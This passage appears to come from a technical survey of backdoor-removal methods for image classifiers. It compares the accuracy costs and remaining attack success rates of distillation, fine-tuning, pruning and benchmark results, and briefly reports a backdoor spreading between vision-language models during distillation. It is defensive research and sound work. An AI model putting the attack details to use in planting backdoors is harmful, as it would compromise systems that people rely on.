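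ARGD had almost no accuracy advantage over NAD in a later test. Ying and Wu (2023), in *NBA*, reran both methods on WRN-16-1 networks with the same kinds of attack and a 5% clean set. NAD lowered accuracy by an average of 0.91 points and ARGD by 0.80. ARGD left less of the backdoor, with an ASR of 2.77% compared with 4.68% for NAD.

Ying and Wu's own method, neural behaviour alignment, lost no accuracy on average, though it lost 2.23 points against Blended and gained 2.35 points against Refool. In one part of the method, the student imitates the teacher's activity and softened predictions on clean images. In the other, the student receives images with small distortions that tend to set off the backdoor, while the teacher receives the undistorted versions. The imitation part alone gave 83.91% accuracy and an ASR of 2.55%. Adding the distorted images lowered the ASR by one point, to 1.52%,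 and accuracy by 2.77 points, to 81.14%. For most users, the lower ASR would not be worth the lost accuracy, since an ASR of 2.55% is already close to what ordinary classification errors produce in a network of this accuracy.

### NAD's cost in other tests

Other researchers have run NAD with fine-tuned teachers on other networks, and the accuracy loss has varied widely. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* reports results for a ResNet-18 under six attacks. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) tested three larger networks under their own attack, which ties the backdoor closely to the features the network uses for ordinary images. All results below are for CIFAR-10, except that the tests by Li and colleagues and by Ying and Wu include one attack on GTSRB.

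| Tests by | Network | Accuracy before | After NAD | Cost | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | WRN-16-1 | 83.50% | 80.84% | 2.66 | 7% |
| Xia and colleagues | WRN-16-1 | 81.66% | 79.04% | 2.62 | 6% |
| Ying and Wu | WRN-16-1 | 81.08% | 80.17% | 0.91 | 5% |
| *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* | ResNet-18 | 92.74% | 91.82% | 0.92 | 11% |
| Wang and Zhao | VGG-16 | 86.14% | 77.12% | 9.02 | 6% |
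| Wang and Zhao | ResNet-34 | 87.97% | 70.67% | 17.30 | 6% |
| Wang and Zhao | RegNet-Y | 87.31% | 63.01% | 24.30 | 11% |

On the WRN-16-1, Ying and Wu report an accuracy loss 1.75 points smaller than Li and colleagues do, mainly because their networks started out 2.4 points less accurate. After the repair, their networks were still 0.7 points less accurate than those of Li and colleagues.

The losses of 9 to 24 points are harder to explain. The teacher and student had the same architecture (the same layout of layers) in every row, so an architectural mismatch cannot be the cause. The attack may be responsible, since correcting features that serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task would also disturb the ordinary task. But Wang and Zhao do not report how they chose β, and a value that suits a WRN-16-1 may be far too high for a RegNet-Y.

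### Teachers trained from scratch

A fine-tuned teacher always has the student's architecture, because it is a copy of the student. A defender who wants a teacher with a different architecture has to get it another way. In these experiments, that teacher was trained from random weights on the 5% clean set, so its training data included no poisoned images but consisted of only 2,500 images.

Attention maps can be compared between networks of different sizes. Adding up the channels removes differences in the number of channels, and every WideResNet has three groups of layers, with each group's output the same height and width across networks however many layers the group contains.

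Li and colleagues used five teachers, each trained from scratch, to try to remove a BadNets backdoor from a WRN-16-1 student. Before the repair, the student had an accuracy of 85.65% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. The top row repeats the result with a fine-tuned teacher.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy after | Cost | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-16-1, fine-tuned | about 81% | 81.17% | 4.48 | 4.77% |
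| WRN-16-1, from scratch | 61.21% | 74.53% | 11.12 | 4.55% |
| WRN-10-2, from scratch | 63.78% | 78.36% | 7.29 | 4.68% |
| WRN-16-2, from scratch | 64.25% | 78.68% | 6.97 | 3.04% |
| WRN-40-1, from scratch | 63.35% | 78.87% | 6.78 | 2.95% |
| WRN-40-2, from scratch | 64.53% | 79.07% | 6.58 | 3.74% |

The figure of about 81% for the fine-tuned teacher is an estimate from the result of plain fine-tuning in the same study.

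Xia and colleagues ran a similar test with both NAD and ARGD. They used a clean-label attack that succeeded on only 45.94% of triggered images before the repair, and their WRN-16-1 student started at 82.43% accuracy. The top row again comes from their main test.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Accuracy after NAD | Cost | ASR | Accuracy after ARGD | Cost | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
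| WRN-16-1, fine-tuned | not reported | 79.66% | 2.77 | 9.56% | 80.18% | 2.25 | 5.32% |
| WRN-16-1, from scratch | 67.51% | 64.76% | 17.67 | 6.16% | 74.02% | 8.41 | 4.84% |
| WRN-10-1, from scratch | 62.31% | 60.46% | 21.97 | 5.96% | 70.78% | 11.65 | 4.55% |
| WRN-16-2, from scratch | 68.93% | 66.63% | 15.80 | 7.98% | 76.11% | 6.32 | 5.46% |
| WRN-40-2, from scratch | 69.01% | 67.15% | 15.28 | 8.08% | 76.45% | 5.98 | 4.92% |

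Every from-scratch teacher led to a larger loss of accuracy than the fine-tuned one, including the WRN-16-1, which has the same architecture as the student. So a mismatch between the teacher's and student's architectures isn't the main cause of the larger loss.

### Mismatch or a weak teacher?

The from-scratch WRN-16-1 teacher has the same architecture as the student, so any extra loss compared with the fine-tuned teacher must come from the difference in training. That extra loss is 6.64 points in the BadNets test. In the clean-label test, it is 14.90 points with NAD and 6.16 with ARGD. Li and colleagues also conclude that a poor teacher misleads the student into learning flawed features.

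If an architecture mismatch caused an additional loss of accuracy, the teacher with the same architecture as the student should produce a more accurate student than the other teachers trained from scratch. In the BadNets test, its student was the least accurate, by about four points. The teacher itself was also the least accurate, by two to three points.

In the clean-label test, the students rank in the same order of accuracy as their teachers with both NAD and ARGD, and the same-architecture teacher and its students are third of four. A rough check shows no visible advantage from sharing an architecture once the teacher's accuracy is taken into account. The same-architecture teacher has 67.51% accuracy, and linear interpolation between the results for the WRN-10-1 and WRN-16-2 teachers gives an expected student accuracy of about 65.3% after NAD and 75.0% after ARGD. Its students reached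 slightly less, 64.76% and 74.02%.

The WRN-40-2 was the best teacher for a WRN-16-1 in both tests, although it has 40 layers to the student's 16 and is twice as wide. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Mitra and Wu, 2025) cites earlier work which found that a student does worse when the gap in size between it and its teacher is large, which would suggest that the WRN-40-2 should have been the worst. That work concerned ordinary distillation, where the teacher is normally well trained, whereas here the teachers were all poor and the larger ones were less so.

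However, the link between teacher and student accuracy is based on few results. Across the five from-scratch teachers in the BadNets test, the correlation is 0.95, but most of it comes from one weak teacher, WRN-16-1. Among the other four, whose accuracies are within 1.2 points of each other, the correlation is only 0.34. The correlations in the clean-label test, 0.99 for NAD and 0.98 for ARGD, also depend heavily on a weak teacher, WRN-10-1.

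Teacher accuracy also cannot explain the difference between the two studies. Li and colleagues' student reached 74.53% with a from-scratch WRN-16-1 teacher at 61.21%. Xia and colleagues' NAD student reached only 64.76%, although its teacher, of the same design, was more accurate at 67.51%. All of Li and colleagues' students finished 13 to 16 points above their teachers, while Xia and colleagues' NAD students finished two or three points below theirs. The imitation term probably had more influence in Xia and colleagues' tests, so the student lost more of what it had learned in matching a poor teacher. The different attacks may also have contributed, and neither group reports the β it used in these tests.

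A better experiment would train teachers of several architectures to the same accuracy, or several teachers of one architecture to different accuracies. Li and colleagues came closest to this when they gave the defender 20% of the training data. Distillation with a teacher trained from scratch then lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points more than distillation with a fine-tuned teacher.

Both tests also used only one dataset and one very small student. A larger student has more accuracy to lose, and might need less help from its teacher or follow a bad one more closely. The teachers were all WideResNets, so the tests varied depth and width but not the type of network. Only one teacher, the WRN-10-1 in the clean-label test, had fewer weights than the student, and it was the least accurate teacher in that test. The WRN-10-2, which Li and colleagues describe as a small teacher, has more weights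 than the 16-layer student because doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights in each layer.

### Whether larger teachers leave more of the backdoor

Xia and colleagues observe that larger teachers produced more accurate students but also a higher ASR, and they describe high accuracy and low ASR as conflicting aims. With NAD, the ASR rose from 5.96% with the smallest teacher to 8.08% with the largest. ARGD showed no steady trend, and its ASR was lower with the largest teacher (4.92%) than with WRN-16-2 (5.46%).

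In the BadNets test, larger teachers mostly removed more of the backdoor. The attack success rate was 4.55% with the WRN-16-1 teacher and between 2.95% and 3.74% with the three largest. Student accuracy was also higher with those three, so removing more of the backdoor did not require giving up accuracy.

Ordinary classification errors account for part of the remaining ASR, about 2.3% at 79% accuracy and 3.9% at 65% if the errors are spread evenly across classes. Subtracting them leaves 0.6 to 2.3 points in the BadNets test and 1.6 to 4.4 in the clean-label test with NAD. Li and colleagues' results for BadNets with the same fine-tuned method ranged from 3.81% to 4.77%, so a one-point difference between two teachers may just reflect variation between training runs.

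The clean-label results also may not hold for a stronger backdoor. The attack initially worked on less than half of the triggered images, while the versions used by Li and colleagues and by Ying and Wu worked on 98% to 99%.

### A suspect teacher and a new student

So far the student has been the backdoored network. When a company downloads a large classifier and distils it into a smaller one, for example to run on phones, the suspect network is the teacher instead. The student starts from random weights, so it can only acquire a backdoor by imitating the teacher.

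Lee and colleagues say that distillation on clean data typically removes artificial triggers. The results in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) vary widely by attack. After plain distillation on CIFAR-100, one conventional attack with a hidden trigger had an ASR of only 21% to 24% in the students. Two other attacks, CKD and LBA, still had ASRs of between 73% and 96%. CKD was designed to survive distillation, and LBA was designed to survive transfer learning, in which a user adapts a trained network to a new task.

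Chen and colleagues' own method, RobustKD, cleans the teacher's internal activity before the student imitates it. They had noticed that this activity varied more in backdoored networks than in clean ones, typically by at least 30%. RobustKD therefore adds a correction to it that reduces the variance while keeping the classifications correct. When they reduced the variance without also trying to keep the classifications correct, accuracy usually fell by about 6%, and by up to 8%.

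The RobustKD experiments on CIFAR-100 used a WRN-28-4 with 5.87 million weights as the teacher and tried four students. In the table, the cost is a student's accuracy after plain distillation minus the accuracy of the same kind of student after RobustKD. It excludes any accuracy lost by switching to a smaller network.

| Student | Difference from teacher | Weights | Cost, CKD | Cost, LBA | ASR after, CKD | ASR after, LBA |
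|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-16-4 | Depth | 2.77 million | 1.08 | 1.22 | 13.32% | 1.61% |
| WRN-28-2 | Width | 1.47 million | 2.26 | 1.47 | 10.94% | 3.56% |
| WRN-16-2 | Depth and width | 0.70 million | 3.66 | 2.37 | 4.32% | 2.67% |
| ResNet-56 | Type of network | 0.86 million | 4.05 | 3.68 | 3.31% | 0.72% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a student with a similar structure learns more from its teacher, including more of the backdoor. This fits the CKD results, where the two students most like the teacher lost less accuracy but kept an ASR of 11% to 13%, compared with 3% to 4% for the other two. With a modified version of CKD that keeps the variance low, the similar students again had higher ASRs, at 16% and 19%, compared with 13% and 14% for the others.

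The LBA results don't fit as well, since the WRN-16-4 kept less of the backdoor than the WRN-16-2. Before cleaning, similarity to the teacher made little difference with either attack. With CKD, plain distillation gave ASRs of 94% and 96% for the similar students and 90% and 94% for the others. A larger teacher, Pyramid-200, also gave mixed results. Its student from the same family, Pyramid-110, kept less of the CKD backdoor than a WRN-28-4 student did, but more of the LBA one.

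Size may explain the accuracy losses just as well as similarity to the teacher does. The similar students are also larger, and a small network may have more difficulty learning from the altered activity. The two groups also had different teachers. The similar students' teacher was about 79% accurate, and the others' was about 81% accurate. Chen and colleagues also report plain distillation twice for two of the pairs, and the repeated accuracies differ by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Differences of one or two points between students are therefore not reliable.

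RobustKD lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.6 points on GTSRB and ImageNet, and by up to 6.05 points on Flower-17, a set of flower photographs with only 170 test images. The 6.05-point loss was for the Pyramid-110 student, which is from the same family as its teacher. The WRN-28-4 student lost 3.71 points against the same attack.

A defender may not be able to match these results. The published procedure adjusts the strength of the correction by checking both the student's accuracy and its ASR, and measuring ASR requires the trigger, which a defender may not have. The students cleaned with the WRN-28-4 teacher also reached 74% to 79% accuracy on CIFAR-100, more than the 70.97% of a normally trained PreAct-ResNet18, so they probably learned from far more clean images than the usual 5%.

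Another option is to repair the teacher first and then distil it. Wang and Zhao did this with the three networks that NAD had badly damaged. They trained new, smaller students on half of the CIFAR-10 training set, 25,000 images with correct labels. The students reached between 83.86% and 86.28% accuracy, even though their repaired teachers had only 63% to 77%. Their accuracy was 2.6 to 5.4 points lower than that of students of the unrepaired teachers, but their ASR was between 3% and 10%, compared with at least 96%.

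A bad teacher did much less harm here than in the from-scratch tests. These students had ten times as many clean images, and the correct labels on those images could make up for many of the teacher's mistakes. But a defender with 25,000 clean images could also train a good classifier without a teacher. A middle option is to reset only some of the suspect network's weights and train the result to imitate the original. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, this lowered accuracy by 1.15 points on average.

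### Vision transformers and other recent tests

The tests with WideResNets provide little evidence about vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them together. NAD relies on three groups of layers with matching outputs. A transformer such as DeiT keeps the same number of patches from its first layer to its last, so a defender would have to choose which of its layers correspond to each ResNet group, and a poor choice could itself reduce accuracy.

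Recent cross-architecture experiments with transformers examine how backdoors spread and do not measure how much accuracy is lost by removing them. Ma and colleagues distilled a ResNet-18 and a DeiT-Small into the smaller DeiT-Tiny on ten classes of ImageNet. Their teachers were clean and the attacker had poisoned the distillation data, so there was no backdoored network to repair.

*As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) includes a test with two vision-language models, which answer in text. The teacher was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the student was InternVL2.5-4B, a smaller model from a different family with a different image encoder. During training, the student wrote its own responses and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each word or word fragment. With a poisoning ratio of 10%, the backdoor passed to the student, even though training changed only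 the student's language side and not the part that processes images.

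## Experiments that vary the defender's clean data

Most of the repairs described so far used a clean set of 5% of the training data. A real defender may have far fewer images, or images that nobody has labelled. Either difference can change the accuracy loss more than the choice of repair method does.

### From 1% to 20% clean data

Xia and colleagues tested four methods with 1% to 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images (500 to 10,000). The results are averages over six attacks on a WRN-16-1, which started with 81.66% accuracy and an ASR of 87.53%. "Path repair" is the method that trains a path between two networks. Each cell shows the accuracy lost in percentage points, calculated from the reported accuracies, with the remaining ASR in brackets.

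| Clean data | Fine-tuning | Path repair | NAD | ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.62 (7.78%) | 1.78 (41.34%) | 17.60 (6.38%) | 5.09 (3.58%) |
| 5% | 2.35 (6.29%) | 2.56 (17.49%) | 2.62 (5.70%) | 1.28 (2.41%) |
| 10% | 0.91 (6.66%) | 1.37 (14.21%) | 0.97 (5.18%) | 0.45 (3.01%) |
| 20% | −0.51 (4.38%) | −0.40 (7.01%) | −0.65 (3.91%) | −0.86 (2.64%) |

The choice of method matters most when clean data is scarce. With 20% clean data, all four methods raised accuracy slightly and finished within half a point of each other. With 1%, the most and least accurate results were almost 16 points apart. Path repair lost the least accuracy, but two-fifths of the attacks still worked. ARGD lost about as much accuracy as plain fine-tuning, but its attack success rate (ASR) was less than half as high. At ARGD's accuracy of 76.57%, ordinary mistakes alone would produce an ASR of about 2.6%, so ARGD left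 little of the backdoor.

More clean data does not help every method. In a similar sweep by Li and colleagues, Fine-Pruning gained almost nothing from more than 5%. They suggest that backdoor and ordinary neurons are so mixed in the last convolutional layer of this small network that pruning the layer causes damage that retraining can't undo.

### Two results for NAD at 1%

NAD's loss of 17.60 points with 1% clean data is far larger than the 4.69 points that its inventors, Li and colleagues, measured. With 5% clean data, the two groups' results were almost identical, at 2.66 and 2.62 points.

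At 1%, NAD left an ASR of 35.93% in Li and colleagues' tests and 6.38% in Xia and colleagues' tests, so the repair with the smaller accuracy loss also left much more of the backdoor in place.

The difference in datasets cannot explain the gap. Li and colleagues ran one of their six attacks on GTSRB, a traffic sign dataset, and the other five on CIFAR-10, while Xia and colleagues ran all six on CIFAR-10. If removing the five CIFAR-10 backdoors had lowered accuracy by an average of 17.6 points in Li and colleagues' tests, the GTSRB network's accuracy would have had to rise by about 60 points to produce their overall average. It started at 82%, so it could rise by at most 18 points.

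The poisoning ratios are a better candidate, but they account only for the difference in ASR. Xia and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training images in five of their six attacks, and Li and colleagues poisoned between 5% and 10%. The tests of feature shift tuning had shown that fine-tuning removes a backdoor more easily when more of the training data is poisoned. Plain fine-tuning on 5% clean data left an ASR of 6% in Xia and colleagues' networks, compared with 37% in Li and colleagues'. But fine-tuning Xia and colleagues' networks on 1% clean data lowered accuracy by only 5.62 points, so the other 12 points of NAD's accuracy loss must come from the imitation of a teacher, which NAD adds to fine-tuning.

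The teacher's mistakes are unlikely to explain the student's final accuracy of 64%, because a teacher fine-tuned on those 500 images should have been about 76% accurate. The weight on imitation, β, is a more likely cause, since too high a value can ruin a student's accuracy. Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack. Xia and colleagues write that they used the same settings, but do not list the values.

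The training schedule may have made the problem worse. Both groups describe ten passes over the clean set in batches of 64 images, which is 400 weight updates with 2,500 images and 80 with 500. NAD's high initial learning rate damages the student in the first pass, and with a fifth as many updates the student might not recover before the learning rate becomes too low. Neither group says whether it changed β or the number of passes at 1%. Running NAD on the same networks with several values of each would show which explanation is right.

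### Repair without labels

The method in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* needs clean images but no labels. It has three steps:

1. Copy the suspect network. The original becomes the teacher and stays fixed, and the copy becomes the student.
2. Replace a randomly chosen share of the weights in each layer of the student with random values.
3. Run clean images through both networks and train the student to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities.

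Step 2 gives each layer of the student the weights

W_student = (1 − m) ⊙ W_teacher + m ⊙ W_random

where m is 1 for each weight to be reset and 0 for the others. In a ResNet-18, the method resets 1% of the weights in the earliest layers, rising to 27% in the last two blocks, and 10% in the final classification layer.

The loss in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

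D = Σₖ pₖ · log(pₖ / qₖ)

Here pₖ is the teacher's probability for class k and qₖ the student's. Both networks compute their probabilities from their class scores z as

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a temperature that softens the result. If a network scores an image 4 for frog and 2 for cat, and these are the only classes, the probabilities are 88% and 12% at T = 1, but 62% and 38% at T = 4. If the teacher gives 62% and 38% while the student gives 50% and 50%, the loss is about 0.03. It is zero when the two agree.

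Removing the backdoor depends on the reset. Without it, the student would be identical to the teacher, so the loss would start at zero and training would change nothing. After the reset, distillation on clean images restores performance on the ordinary task but little of the backdoor.

Pang and colleagues compared three ways of distributing the weight reset across the layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each method reset about 20% of all weights and used 2,500 images for the repair. The averages cover six attacks, and the networks started at 92.74% accuracy.

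| Layers with the largest share reset | Accuracy after | Cost | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 86.30% | 6.44 | 2.11% |
| All layers equally | 91.39% | 1.35 | 3.87% |
| Late layers | 91.59% | 1.15 | 3.74% |

Early layers detect simple features that all later layers depend on. Pang and colleagues suggest that matching output probabilities on so few images isn't enough to rebuild the early layers. Exactly how the resetting is distributed across layers matters less, since resetting all layers equally lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points more than concentrating on the late ones.

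Using 5,000 images instead of 2,500 reduced the accuracy loss from 1.15 points to 0.63. The average attack success rate rose slightly, from 3.74% to 4.87%, mainly because WaNet's rose from 9.86% to 16.67%.

### Images from other datasets

A method that needs no labels can also use images that belong to none of the network's classes. Pang and colleagues repaired the same CIFAR-10 networks with 2,500 images of traffic signs, with 2,500 Tiny ImageNet photographs, and with a more varied set of 20,000 photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

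| Images used for the repair | Accuracy after | Cost | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.59% | 1.15 | 3.74% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 91.06% | 1.68 | 15.32% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 91.99% | 0.75 | 9.71% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 82.59% | 10.15 | 17.99% |

Varied photographs preserved accuracy nearly as well as CIFAR-10 images did, and the larger set did slightly better. Traffic signs lowered accuracy by ten points, presumably because they have little in common with the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. All three substitutes left more of the backdoor in place than CIFAR-10 images did. The Blended attack still worked on 62% of triggered images after the repair with Tiny ImageNet, and WaNet still worked on 84% after the repair with traffic signs.

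Labelled images from another source can do much more damage. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) set aside 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images before training the network. They compared repairs using these reserved images with repairs using equally large sets of brightness-shifted images, computer-generated images, or ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10 size. The table shows the accuracy of a PreAct-ResNet18 with a BadNets backdoor after repair by each of four methods. The ASR was below 4% in every case, so none of the differences reflects a failed repair.

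| Method | Reserved | Brightness-shifted | Generated | External | Reserved minus external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.72% | 88.23% | 86.19% | 76.42% | 12.30 |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 90.20% | 89.72% | 87.82% | 79.66% | 10.54 |
| ANP | 89.03% | 86.91% | 88.44% | 82.74% | 6.29 |
| Neural Polarizer | 87.85% | 87.58% | 87.30% | 84.33% | 3.52 |

The external images worsened results most for fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and least for Neural Polarizer, which freezes the network and trains one added layer.

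Fine-tuning on labels thus lowered accuracy by 12 points more with external photographs than with reserved images. In Pang and colleagues' distillation tests, Tiny ImageNet photographs lowered accuracy by only half a point more than CIFAR-10 images did. The networks and photographs differed, but the training target probably matters too. Training on labels pushes the network towards certainty about unfamiliar pictures, which may take large changes to its weights, whereas distillation only trains the student to match the suspect network's existing responses.

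Another test by Pang and colleagues supports this explanation. They replaced the teacher's probabilities for each image with a single label, the most likely class. The accuracy loss grew by 1.09 points with CIFAR-10 images and by 2.29 points with Tiny ImageNet images.

Wei and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by adjusting the images before the repair. For each image x with label y, they look for a small change ε that makes the suspect network more confident of the label:

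min over ε of L(f(x + ε), y), with a limit on how much any pixel may change

The adjusted images produce internal activity closer to that of the original training images. Adjusting external images raised accuracy after plain fine-tuning from 76.42% to 85.06%, still below the 88.72% for unadjusted reserved images.

The losses were much larger on Tiny ImageNet. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning with generated images left a network backdoored with BadNets at 15.39% accuracy, compared with almost 58% for a normally trained network of the same kind. Adjusting the images raised the backdoored network's accuracy to 39.62%. Generated images therefore seem to be a poor substitute for real ones on a dataset with 200 classes, at least with this method.

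Wei and colleagues also tested the methods with clean images that the network had already seen in training. These preserved accuracy best with every method, although plain fine-tuning on them did little against the Blended attack. Most published experiments take their clean images from the training data, so their accuracy losses may be smaller than those a defender with newly collected images would see.

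### Why repairs raised accuracy on GTSRB

New images can also make a repair look better than it is. When Pang and colleagues repaired traffic sign networks, five of the six comparison methods that used labels raised accuracy by 1.8 to 1.9 points. Plain fine-tuning raised it from 97.91% to 99.81%, removing about nine in ten of the network's errors, but left an ASR of 54.87%.

The clean images came from the original test set, which Pang and colleagues had split into one part for the repair and one for measuring accuracy. The network had therefore never seen the repair images, and fine-tuning on them amounted to adding 2,500 labelled examples to its training data. The two methods that did not gain fit this explanation:

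- ANP, which prunes neurons without retraining the network, lost about two points.
- The unlabelled method lost 0.86 points. It also used the new images, but it learned the teacher's answers to them, including the wrong ones.

With 5,000 new images, the unlabelled method gained 0.25 points.

On GTSRB, repairs raised accuracy less when they used images from the training set instead of the test set. Fine-Pruning raised accuracy by 0.60 points in Iwahana and colleagues' tests, which used 5% of the training data as the clean set, and by 1.81 points in Pang and colleagues' tests. Yet Iwahana and colleagues' networks had more room to improve, since they started at 94.23% accuracy. New images do not always raise accuracy, however. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on test images, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

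### A few hundred images

Several methods can repair a CIFAR-10 network with 500 clean images and little loss of accuracy. Logit-Margin Repulsion (2026) reduced accuracy by about half a percentage point on average with a 1% clean set. The same percentage is a much harder test on datasets with more classes, because each class then has only a handful of images.

In *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, Min, Pham and Sun (2024) tested ULRL ("unlearn and relearn") on four datasets with 1% clean data. Like some of the pruning methods, ULRL first trains a copy of the network to misclassify the clean images. It then flags the neurons whose weights changed unusually much, but only in the last layer, which has one neuron for each class. In one CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor, it flagged two of the ten neurons, including the one for the target class.

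The method then goes back to the original network, resets the flagged neurons to random weights and fine-tunes the whole network to minimise

L + α · Σ cos(wᵢ, wᵢ⁰), summed over the flagged neurons

where L is the loss on the clean images, wᵢ a neuron's current weights, wᵢ⁰ its weights in the backdoored network and cos the cosine of the angle between the two. As in feature shift tuning, the method of Min, Qin and colleagues, the added term turns the weights away from their old direction. But feature shift tuning resets the whole last layer, not just the flagged neurons.

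Min, Pham and Sun report that ULRL raised average accuracy on all four datasets with a PreAct-ResNet18. The averages are misleading because they include the Blind attack, which had badly damaged some networks before the repair. On Tiny ImageNet, the network attacked with Blind started at 2.04% accuracy and gained 54.53 points. The table shows accuracy changes in points, and the two columns without Blind are recalculated from the individual results.

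| Dataset | Clean images per class | ULRL, as reported | ULRL without Blind | Feature shift tuning without Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | +0.66 | −0.09 | +0.04 |
| GTSRB | about 9 | +5.18 | −0.98 | −9.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | +2.26 | −0.93 | −21.74 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5 | +4.57 | −1.68 | −32.67 |

ULRL still did well without the Blind results, losing less than two points of accuracy on average, with an average ASR below 3% on every dataset. The CIFAR-10 figure slightly understates the loss because it includes gains of about four points on each of two clean-label networks that started below 85%. Without those two networks as well, the loss is about one point.

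Feature shift tuning matched ULRL on CIFAR-10 but lost 22 points on CIFAR-100 and 33 on Tiny ImageNet. Resetting the whole last layer of a Tiny ImageNet network means relearning 200 classes from five images each, while ULRL keeps the weights of every class it does not flag. Hyperparameter choices may also have contributed, because Min, Pham and Sun chose ULRL's learning rate and α by dataset but ran feature shift tuning with its original implementation. They set α to 0.001 on the three harder datasets, so the term that pushes weights away from their old values probably had little effect there.

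Like Iwahana and colleagues' method, other methods failed on GTSRB with about nine images per class. In Min, Pham and Sun's tests, I-BAU reduced accuracy by 41 points on average, again excluding Blind. It had increased accuracy in Zeng and colleagues' tests with 5,000 images.

ULRL was less successful on a different type of network, a VGG19 on CIFAR-10, where it lowered accuracy by 1.89 points and left an average ASR of 12.66%. Min, Pham and Sun write that a higher learning rate would remove some of the remaining backdoors with little loss of accuracy, but a defender without the trigger would not know that the default rate had failed.

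They also varied the clean set on CIFAR-10 from 50 to 5,000 images. With 50 or 100, accuracy fell moderately and several backdoors survived, possibly because that is too few images to identify reliably which neurons to reset. Results were best with 500 to 1,000 images and less consistent with larger sets. This loss of consistency is unusual for a repair method and may mean that the settings suited a 1% clean set and needed adjusting for larger ones.

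### No images at all

Zheng and colleagues' method needs no data because it uses only the network's weights to choose which channels to prune. In their own tests, it lowered accuracy by about a point or less. Iwahana and colleagues measured far larger losses in 2025, using ResNet-18 networks and six attacks.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | After | Cost | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.73% | 75.73% | 18.00 | 29.33% |
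| GTSRB | 94.23% | 80.75% | 13.48 | 51.96% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 62.16% | 52.56% | 9.60 | 1.84% |

WaNet accounts for much of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. With WaNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.41% to 10.23% and the attack success rate was 100%, as it would be if the pruned network labelled almost every picture as the target class. Without WaNet, the average loss was 4.96 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.50 on GTSRB. On Tiny ImageNet, the BadNets network lost the most accuracy, 26.89 points, while the Trojan network lost only 1.99.

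Lin and colleagues had seen a similar collapse with WaNet and suggested that the method may not suit PreAct-ResNet18. Iwahana and colleagues also saw it in an ordinary ResNet-18, so the network type is not the whole explanation. An unsuitable pruning threshold may also be a cause.

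## Benchmarks that run many removal methods under one protocol

The measured accuracy loss from a single method can vary widely between studies. With a fine-tuned teacher, NAD lowered accuracy by 1 to 24 points, depending on the study and the network. A benchmark removes part of this variation by running every method on the same backdoored networks, with the same amount of clean data and settings fixed in advance. The results then depend on how well those settings suit each method.

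### How BackdoorBench works

BackdoorBench started in 2022 with eight attacks, nine defences, four datasets, five types of network and five poisoning ratios from 0.1% to 10%. This makes 8,000 combinations, counting the undefended networks. By 2024, Wu and colleagues had extended it to 20 attacks and 32 defences, and had published results from 11,492 runs. Testing every attack against every defence on all four datasets, four types of network and five ratios would take 51,200 runs, so the published results cover less than a quarter of these. An older benchmark, TrojanZoo, has 8 attacks and 14 defences and examines the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

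*Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, gives the full CIFAR-10 results for the original version. Five of the nine defences repair an existing network, and the other four work from the poisoned training data. The repairs use a 5% clean set and, in most cases, make 100 passes over it.

Wu and colleagues kept each method's hyperparameter values the same in every test. They used the values recommended by the method's inventors or looked for values that reproduced the published results in one setting. They argue that a defender has no rule for choosing better values, so a method that works only after careful tuning should score badly. This is a reasonable way to test what a defender would get in practice, but it is less informative about the smallest accuracy loss a method can achieve.

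Neural Cleanse, one of the five repair methods, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign clean images to a given class, and does this for every class. If one class needs an unusually small pattern, the method treats that pattern as a likely trigger and uses it to repair the network. Otherwise, it leaves the network unchanged.

### Accuracy cost on CIFAR-10

The table summarises the supplement's results at a poisoning ratio of 5% for 40 backdoored networks, made by using eight attacks on each of five types of network. ANP was tested on only 32 because it does not suit the version of VGG-19 that Wu and colleagues used. The last two columns include only networks whose ASR was above 50% before the repair, and a backdoor counts as removed if the ASR fell below 10%. All figures are calculated from the individual results.

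| Method | Mean cost | Median cost | Worst cost | Mean ASR after | Strong backdoors removed | Mean cost when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.33 | 0.99 | 6.12 | 38% | 5 of 31 | 2.11 |
| Fine-Pruning | 2.39 | 0.05 | 53.60 | 57% | 1 of 31 | 0.29 |
| NAD | 0.93 | 1.43 | 4.06 | 43% | 3 of 31 | 2.67 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.78 | 0.01 | 7.23 | 33% | 18 of 31 | 3.22 |
| ANP | 3.94 | 4.54 | 9.22 | 22% | 15 of 25 | 5.57 |

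Most repaired networks stayed within a few points of their original accuracy, but the backdoor survived in many of them. The average attack success rate (ASR) before repair was 71%. Fine-Pruning had a median accuracy loss of almost zero but removed only one of the 31 strong backdoors. NAD had the lowest mean accuracy loss and removed three.

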